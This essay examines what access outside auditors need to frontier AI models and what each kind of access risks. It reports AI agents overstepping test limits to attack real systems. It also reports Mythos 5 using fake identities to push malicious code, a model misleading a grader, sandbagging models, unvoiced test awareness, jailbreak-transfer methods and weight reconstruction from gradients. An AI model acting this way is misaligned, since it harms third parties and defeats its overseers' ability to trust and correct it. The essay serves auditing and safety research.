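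Developers can separate the two uses by volume. Distillers take traces in bulk. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's reasoning pipeline in ten days. An auditor who wants to know why a model failed a test may need only a few hundred traces, so a developer can cap the number that leaves its servers without hindering that work. The cap would hinder an auditor looking for a rare thought, because the rule of 3/p applies to reasoning as much as to answers. That auditor has to search hundreds of thousands of traces, but could do so with software that runs on the developer's machines and returns only counts and a few excerpts.

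## Models with safeguards off, and inside information about them

A reasoning trace can reveal that a model declined a dangerous task, but not how well the model would have done if it had tried. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do learns little from a refusal, and just as little when a classifier blocks the answer. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of task with probability r and succeeds in a fraction c of the attempts it does make. The auditor sees a success rate of

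s = (1 − r) × c

A success rate of 3% could come from a model that always tries and almost always fails, or from one that refuses 95% of the time and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The second model would be far more dangerous if anyone found a way past the refusals. An auditor who counts the refusals can correct for them by dividing the success rate by the share of tasks the model attempted, but this works only if the model refuses at random. If it mostly refuses the tasks where its help would matter most, the auditor learns little about those tasks from the remaining attempts.

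Long tasks make the problem worse because one refusal can end the run. A model with a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps would finish only about 36% of runs (0.95 to the 20th power), even if it could do every step perfectly.

An auditor could look for a jailbreak instead, but the result would depend on the auditor's skill, and the auditor couldn't tell a weak jailbreak from a weak model. Auditors therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch off the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues note that these also help an auditor estimate how much protection the filters give. The auditor can then test either the standard or the helpful-only model, with classifiers on or off, and each of the four combinations helps answer a different question.

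| Refusal training | Classifiers | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | What the model can do when it cooperates |
| On | Off | How much the model itself refuses |
| Off | On | How much the classifiers stop when the model cooperates |
| On | On | What the public can get |

Testing a helpful-only model doesn't guarantee an upper bound on what the model can do. It can still underperform on purpose, or fail because the auditor gave it poor tools. But a low score from a helpful-only model is much better evidence of safety than a low score from the public version, which someone may jailbreak soon after release.

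Auditors also ask for higher rate limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. On the harder challenges, AISI averages five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens. An account capped at a million tokens a day would need 50 days for a run that used all 50 million, longer than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice sets as a minimum for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues.

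Auditors can't answer every question with a helpful-only model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. When a model refuses a task, the run doesn't show whether it would have sabotaged it. Removing the refusals would produce more complete runs, but the auditors would then be testing a different model from the one they wanted to learn about.

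### Who received what in 2026

AISI is a trusted testing partner, so it can switch off developers' filters. According to its *Incident Report*, it did so in July 2026 when testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking ability. Anthropic also tests its models in environments built by Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models in those tests lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. This setup matches the second row of the table, although Anthropic sometimes uses helpful-only versions in other tests.

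According to Hurel and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic thanks CAISI and AISI for testing its safeguards. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report using only the document itself.

How long auditors have with a model matters as much as which version they get. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. An auditor who has the right version but only four days to test it may find nothing beyond what existing test software can find.

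### What a misuser would do with the auditor's version

A thief who stole a frontier model's weights would still need hardware and engineers to run it. Someone with an account on the helpful-only version needs neither, because the developer runs the model on its own servers. The account is temporary, but a criminal who wants one working piece of malicious software needs access only until it is written.

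The value of such an account depends on the model's ability. No model could complete expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of them. That figure overstates what a criminal could do, because the tasks are puzzles with a known solution and real networks have defenders. People are still interested in gaining access. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached the model through a vendor's environment within days of its limited release.

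The marginal risk is smaller because the public product already provides some of the same capabilities. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Anthropic's public coding tool in 2025 to write ransomware and attack at least 17 organisations. Anthropic also lets selected partners use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so giving an auditor the same version adds one more account to those that already have it. The marginal risk is greater for a helpful-only model that no customer receives, because the auditor may be the only outsider who has it.

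Hurel and colleagues' matrix of access types and risks largely misses this hazard. It rates the risk of "weaponisation", meaning real-world harm done with the model's abilities, as medium for queries to the model and not applicable for the access type that includes input and output filters. The matrix sorts access by which part of the system the auditor interacts with, so it puts queries to a helpful-only model in the same category as queries to the public one.

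### When the model itself does the harm

Hurel and colleagues, who published in May 2026, focused on risks from people and mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model. That July, models under evaluation attacked real targets from their test environments.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations. AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July. The table compares the two cases in which the models had internet access and so did not need to break out.

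| | AISI's test | Tests in Irregular's environment |
|---|---|---|
| When the actions took place | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Earliest known case January 2026 |
| Runs examined | 122 | 141,006 in the first review |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 | 6 in the first review; a later search found one more incident |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| What the prompt told the model | Nothing against using the internet to target outsiders | That it had no internet access |
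| Who noticed | AISI's security team | Anthropic, looking back through its records |

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

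The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. They occurred in none of the other five models' 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out the behavior in any of those models. If each had about nine runs, a model with a 10% chance of taking such actions in each run would still have about a 39% chance of never taking them. The Mythos 5 figure is also hard to interpret as a rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

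AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models' abilities grew.

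In the Irregular tests, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner left the models with internet access. Either side could have checked the connection, but neither did. The models used basic techniques. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after it had recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

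Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account seems better supported, because a false prompt can explain why a model attacks a real server by mistake, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified the server as real.

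Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts. While gathering records for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the scan found no other case of similar or worse severity. METR has an agreement with Anthropic for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two can extend. The investigation covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR.

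These events show that sampling for rare behaviours can cause harm. An auditor needs 300,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour, and in that many runs it will happen three times on average. This is harmless if the behaviour is a sentence on a screen, but if it is an attack on a stranger's server, the auditor causes an average of three attacks to observe it. The six runs in Anthropic's first review amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500, so a test programme with many tens of thousands of runs can expect such events if its test environment fails to contain the model.

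### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. The halt evidently didn't reach AISI, whose agents went out of bounds from 25 July onwards. Anthropic later described the pause on outside testing as covering models before release, and selected customers already had Mythos 5. In their first accounts, neither AISI nor Anthropic said whether Anthropic warned AISI in those days. OpenAI's disclosure was public by then.

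By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations under new terms. Every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. By default, the test runs in a sealed environment that can connect only to the model, and the tester checks the seal before each evaluation. Testers also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and check that each challenge has a solution. A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions and ends the exercise if the model leaves the permitted scope.

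AISI made similar changes. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also introducing live monitoring and is searching its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

The new practices restrict what auditors can learn. Anthropic asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a false claim about the environment misled its models. Auditors can then see whether a model obeys, but not what it does without being told. AISI discovered the behaviour of Mythos 5 because it had given no such instruction. Auditors could study uninstructed models in a fully simulated world, but a model may recognise the simulation and behave better as a result.

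AISI and Anthropic have already faced this ambiguity. They published separate analyses of the July incident on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. These rates come from one point in one run, so they don't measure how often the behaviour would arise from scratch. AISI found that Mythos 5 often went ahead even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

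Kumari also lists an incident with Meta's model Muse Spark among the cases that exposed weak test environments and access controls, so the problem is not limited to one developer or one tester.

### Filter scores and adversarial test sets

Auditors can also ask for information instead of, or alongside, a more permissive model. Information about the safeguards is a good place to start. A classifier gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1, and blocks requests that score above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

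Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Customers will complain, and the developer will be tempted to raise the threshold. An auditor who knows the threshold and the error rates can check that the developer measured the advertised 95% at the setting it uses.

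An auditor can learn more from a classifier's scores than from a list of blocked requests. Two classifiers might both block all 200 of an auditor's harmful requests, one with scores around 0.9 and the other with scores just above a threshold of 0.5. The second is much more likely to miss slightly different requests. The same information would be useful to an attacker, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors view thresholds only in a monitored environment, for a limited time and with their actions recorded.

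An adversarial test set is a collection of prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. An auditor who has the developer's set can see which attacks the developer has considered and check whether it tuned the model to its own test. If the model resists 99% of the developer's prompts but only 80% of the auditor's new ones, the 99% figure is a poor guide to how well the model will resist attacks that outsiders invent.

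Of all the inside information discussed here, a file of prompts written to get past a model's safeguards would probably help a criminal most directly if it leaked. The developer has already paid skilled people to write the prompts, and some may still work. Each prompt loses value once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, but it may work on other companies' models, whose developers don't know it exists. The developer also can't disable a copied file the way it can switch off an account.

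### Training data and internal results

Information about training data helps an auditor interpret a low score. If a model scores low on dangerous biology, the developer may have removed the material from the training data, or the model may be withholding information. Charnock and colleagues list details that would help to tell these apart, such as estimates of how much dual-use material (useful for both good and harmful purposes) got past the filters and how common it is in each language. A developer might filter English text carefully but miss the same material in another language.

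How the developer trained the model can matter even more than what data it used. Anthropic revealed in August that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some training runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An auditor who relies on reasoning traces needs to know about such an accident, and could hardly discover it from the traces.

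Anthropic also found problems in over 10% of the training environments it reviewed during a freeze in the spring, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To study the effects, it trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that an auditor could learn something about a model's likely behaviour from the share of flawed environments in its training. But because Anthropic chose the 80 for their flaws, an auditor can't infer from the result how large a share is dangerous.

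Competitors would also want these records. Hurel and colleagues see a high risk that access to training data would let someone reconstruct a model's capabilities, because the methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques together make up a blueprint of the model. They see a medium risk that someone could use the knowledge to plant harmful material where the developer will collect it. Information can also leak without being stolen. They cite a Business Insider report that a contractor to Anthropic left a folder open to the public with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. They found no evidence that anyone misused it.

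An auditor may not need the data itself. Charnock and colleagues list controlled querying of datasets as one option, which would let an auditor count the documents on a topic without taking them away. A rival would learn much less from these counts than from the documents, though many well-chosen counts could still reveal how the developer mixes its data.

Internal test results help an auditor spot selective reporting. At a minimum, a developer can give an assurance about them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. Such an assurance takes little effort and leaks almost nothing, but it doesn't let the auditor judge whether the internal tests were any good. Full reports and transcripts can show that a model failed because it lacked a tool, or that the developer tested it only with the safeguards on.

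METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument this way, but they have to take the underlying measurements on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Under such terms, though, the public can see only the reviews that a developer has allowed.

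Internal results give a competitor an early look at what the next model can and can't do. They may also show an attacker weaknesses that the developer has found but not fixed, and Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts could contain hazardous details, for example about specific pathogens. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk from evaluation data as medium for capability reconstruction and for getting past safeguards, and high for accidental exposure. A developer can reduce the danger by removing details that don't affect the conclusions, but the auditor then has to trust the developer's view of which details those are.

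### What auditors carry from one company to the next

Auditors remember some inside information even when they take no files with them, and the same few organisations test the models of rival developers. AISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models side by side in July, and Irregular, which built the tests involved in Anthropic's incidents, has also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Such an auditor's most valuable knowledge may be of which methods failed. A researcher who has seen one developer spend months on a training method that didn't work can save another developer those months with a hint. A confidentiality agreement forbids the researcher to describe the method, but they will still remember it, and it would be hard to prove that they had hinted at it. Charnock and colleagues take the idea of separation of duties from other industries. Here it could mean that different people work on rival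 developers' models, though a small organisation may not have enough specialists.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Hurel and colleagues illustrate capability reconstruction with the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He worked for the developer, so he didn't need an auditor's access. Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that the evidence for others isn't fully public.

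The knowledge that worries developers also makes auditors better at their job. An auditor who has seen how one company's classifier fails knows where to look in another's. AISI had given the same challenge to six other models, so it could tell that Mythos 5 stood out. A rule limiting each auditor to one developer would prevent such comparisons and leave the auditor financially dependent on the company it was supposed to check.

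## Reading activations and gradients

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams with different access to find out what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded, and that the team that failed was the only one that could only query the model. The successful teams could search the model's training data as well as see its internals, so the exercise doesn't show how much the internals contributed. This weakens it as evidence that auditors should have access to them.

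*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to sending people to a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor won by discovering that the model knew it was exploiting its scorers' errors.

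When AI agents later played the same game, some of them had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one concept. These agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented study and failed when it didn't, so the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. Researchers have since tried to measure how much access to the internals adds on its own, and it is less than the 2025 exercise suggests.

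### Training a probe

The simplest way to use activations is to train a probe. The auditor collects activations from texts in which the model is lying, say, and from texts in which it is honest. The auditor then fits one weight for each number in an activation h, plus a constant b, so that

score = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the lies and near 0 for the honest texts. (σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The model itself doesn't change, and fitting a few thousand weights takes very little computing. Afterwards the probe can score any new text that the model reads or writes.

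A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the auditor meant to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem in a game. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they scored at least 10 percentage points lower on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes.

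The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. Their black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so their transcripts looked like those of a genuinely weak model. A probe for deception did better and correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tasks, but it also raised false alarms on honest models with distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. The auditors had conflicting evidence and no good way to tell which of it to trust. They classified two of the five models correctly in a second phase, when they could also fine-tune the models.

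The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also directly trained models to sandbag, so the game represents a dishonest developer better than a model that accidentally learns to underperform.

### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question that the auditor trained it on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a tool that describes an activation in ordinary language without needing a question, which they call a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It has two parts. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a short text about it, and the reconstructor gets only this text and tries to work out the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ:

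L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, though, and NLAs often invent details, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the original text, and not for claims about what the model was doing.

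The tool is most useful for raising suspicions that people can test in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA texts referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after an instruction not to, and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA text described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned this.

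Given Apollo's trouble with Opus 4.6, the most important use is to look for test awareness that a model doesn't voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens in each transcript from 16 evaluations, and counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

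These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at only one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware (1 − 0.999^50). Real coding sessions scored 4%, which the researchers treat as roughly the level of noise. The method can also undercount awareness. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the passage where it did so. Still, the measured awareness rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. An auditor can therefore use the method to compare two evaluations, which would have been useful to Apollo, but not to say how often a model believes it is being tested.

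In the game with the hidden objective, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other tools won less than 3%, according to Anthropic. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. Its output never mentioned reward models when it read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, but the output of an NLA that read a layer just before the middle did. An auditor with access to only one layer may therefore miss this kind of evidence.

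In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked an open model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from NLA texts about its own activations than from the passage itself. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's answers when it was given only the passage. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B from the passage alone, which leaves less room for an NLA to improve its guesses. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training made an NLA worse at some auditing tasks even while its reconstructions kept improving.

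Both parts of an NLA start out as copies of the model under study, and the verbalizer keeps the whole architecture. An outside auditor who held the NLA for a closed model would hold a slightly retrained copy of that model, so the NLA has to stay on the developer's machines. The developer also decides how long to train it and on which layer.

### White-box tools against black-box tools

Auditors don't need to see inside a model that misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, and did not flag two harmless ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours.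 It is harder to know what to do about models that conceal something.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russian interests. Each version learned its behaviour either from sample conversations or from documents describing it, and then went through weaker or stronger training against confessing. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right.

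The agent won 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of the time with the three best tools, all of which were black-box. These tools had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or start its answer with given words, while a helper model supplied many varied inputs. Without the helper, these techniques gave no improvement.

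Tools that read or changed activations helped only with the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, often had useful evidence but couldn't turn it into a guess. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human team or a better agent might have used this evidence more effectively.

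These results don't quite favour the access that the public has, because commercial chat interfaces often don't let customers skip the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. An auditor also has to ask for these abilities, which seem worth requesting before activations and reveal far less about the model's weights than activations do.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, looked at a possible flaw in such comparisons. A white-box tool may seem to work when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. They prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions the auditor has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's reading. Then the best possible accuracy rises by at most

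√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures the information that W carries about Y beyond everything else the auditor has. If the model explains itself fully and honestly, I is zero and so is the gain.

To test this, they trained 720 small models (versions of Gemma 2 2B) to make yes-or-no decisions, for example about buying a car, by a hidden rule. Some learned to explain the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the rest. The table gives its accuracy in percent, plus or minus about two points.

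| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients (relevance patching) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer, to show which tokens are already likely at that point. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the model influence one another. Gradients helped by three to five points when the model's explanation was missing or false, and the other white-box tools made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to what each tool measures. Gradients pick out the facts that the rule uses, because changing those facts changes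 the answer. The other tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt, including those that didn't affect the answer.

Gradients helped more when the agent had less evidence, adding about ten points when it saw only three decisions. They would matter more to an auditor with four days than to one with four months.

Behaviours trained into a model for a test may differ from those that arise by themselves, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring ones. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a small program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent read the original conversation and predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, NLAs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about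 an activation) did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

The tools did show the relevant ideas, but the NLA texts contained an explicit statement that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from changing activations, since it could then have run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their test therefore covers reading only. It is about explaining a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so it doesn't measure whether activations help an auditor notice one.

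The test models are another source of doubt. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the training had damaged them. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored less than half as high for naturalness. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities recovered most. So white-box tools may look worse in some of these studies than they would on an undamaged model. They can also look better than they should, because narrow training sometimes leaves an obvious mark in the activations that no commercial model would have.

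These studies mostly compare tools on behaviours that leave traces in the text, where a tool that reads the text well is hard to beat. Concluding from them that activations don't matter to auditors would be too strong. Activations have added the most in detecting test awareness that leaves no trace in the text.

### Searching for the worst input

Gradients also let an auditor search directly for the input that makes a model behave worst. An auditor is unlikely to find that input by guessing, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens.

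The auditor picks a bad answer and defines a loss that falls as the answer becomes more likely, such as

L(prompt) = −log p(bad answer | prompt)

Words don't vary smoothly, so nobody can nudge a token by a small amount. But each token enters the model as an embedding e, and the gradient of L with respect to e predicts roughly what another token with embedding e′ would do in its place:

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

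One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. A string of 20 tokens has two million possible replacements, and a black-box tester would need a separate query to test each one. The estimates are rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so the auditor has to run the model to confirm them.

As with queries, a failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. The auditor also has to specify the bad answer in advance, which is easy for weapon-making instructions but hard for a hidden objective that nobody has guessed.

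### When the attacker runs the same search

An attacker can use the same method to find jailbreaks, and doesn't necessarily need the target model's gradients. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used openly available models to find strings that made those models comply with many different harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. At least one of several strings worked on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, roughly half of those to GPT-4, 66% of those to PaLM 2 and 2% of those to Claude 2.

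They suspected that the strings transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, when a rival publishes a model distilled from another, it gives everyone a closer stand-in for the original to search for such strings on.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found less transfer. Such strings worked poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models, especially on those trained on human preferences between answers.

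These historical rates don't carry over to the closed models of 2026. Developers now commonly run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of their strongest models, so a string has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own training. Claude 2's 2% rate shows that transfer was already unreliable in 2023. A low transfer rate also doesn't show that a model is robust, because the attacker's stand-in may have been a poor one.

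Gradient access to a closed model is sensitive because an attacker who takes over an auditor's access can search for adversarial strings on the target itself. An attacker with only open models has to search on those and hope the strings transfer. Any string found on the target also works on the public version if it has the same weights and the classifiers let the string through. Like the adversarial test sets that developers keep, the string remains useful after the account is closed. Auditors usually need to know how often a search succeeds and on which kinds of request, so the developer can run the search and report those figures without releasing the strings.

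### How internals reveal the weights

Activations and gradients are also products of the weights, so they give information about them. In the simplest case a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · x

For a linear model f(x) = w · x with d weights, the gradient of f with respect to x is w, so a single gradient at any input reveals all the weights. A prediction gives only one equation in the d unknown weights, so an outsider who sees only predictions needs d of them, from linearly independent inputs, to recover w.

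A layer with many outputs works in a similar way. If y = W x and W has d columns, the outsider puts d independent inputs side by side in a table X and the matching outputs in a table Y. Then

Y = W X, and therefore W = Y X⁻¹

Someone who sees only a model's scores can recover its last layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, because the activations that went into the layer stay hidden. An auditor who also sees these activations can solve for the layer without that ambiguity. Every token in a document supplies one pair of activations and scores, so for a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a single document of several thousand tokens could be enough.

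Real networks put nonlinear steps between the layers. A common one, called ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, w₁ · x) + max(0, w₂ · x), with w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (3, −1)

At x = (1, 0) both units are on, and the gradient is w₁ + w₂ = (4, 1). At x = (0, 1) the second unit is off, and the gradient is w₁ = (1, 2). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (3, −1), which is w₂. The on-and-off switching therefore lets the outsider separate the units.

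Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. Their algorithm learns a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units from a number of gradients proportional to h log h, regardless of how many inputs the network has. A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has about 100,000 weights in its first layer, so an outsider would need on the order of 100,000 predictions to determine them, compared with about 460 gradients (h log h) times some constant. In experiments on small networks, their practical methods also needed far fewer queries than methods that used predictions.

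Weights are harder to recover from a frontier model than from a two-layer network. A frontier model's layers multiply activations by one another, and its nonlinear steps are usually smooth curves without the sharp switch that revealed w₂. A gradient with respect to the input also combines the effects of every layer, and many different sets of weights could produce the same combination. These difficulties shrink for someone who sees the activations before and after each matrix, because recovering each matrix is then a separate linear problem again.

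How much of the model an auditor sees therefore matters more than how complicated the model is. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens in *AuditBench* read one of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor never sees the activations of the dozens of layers between that layer and the prompt.

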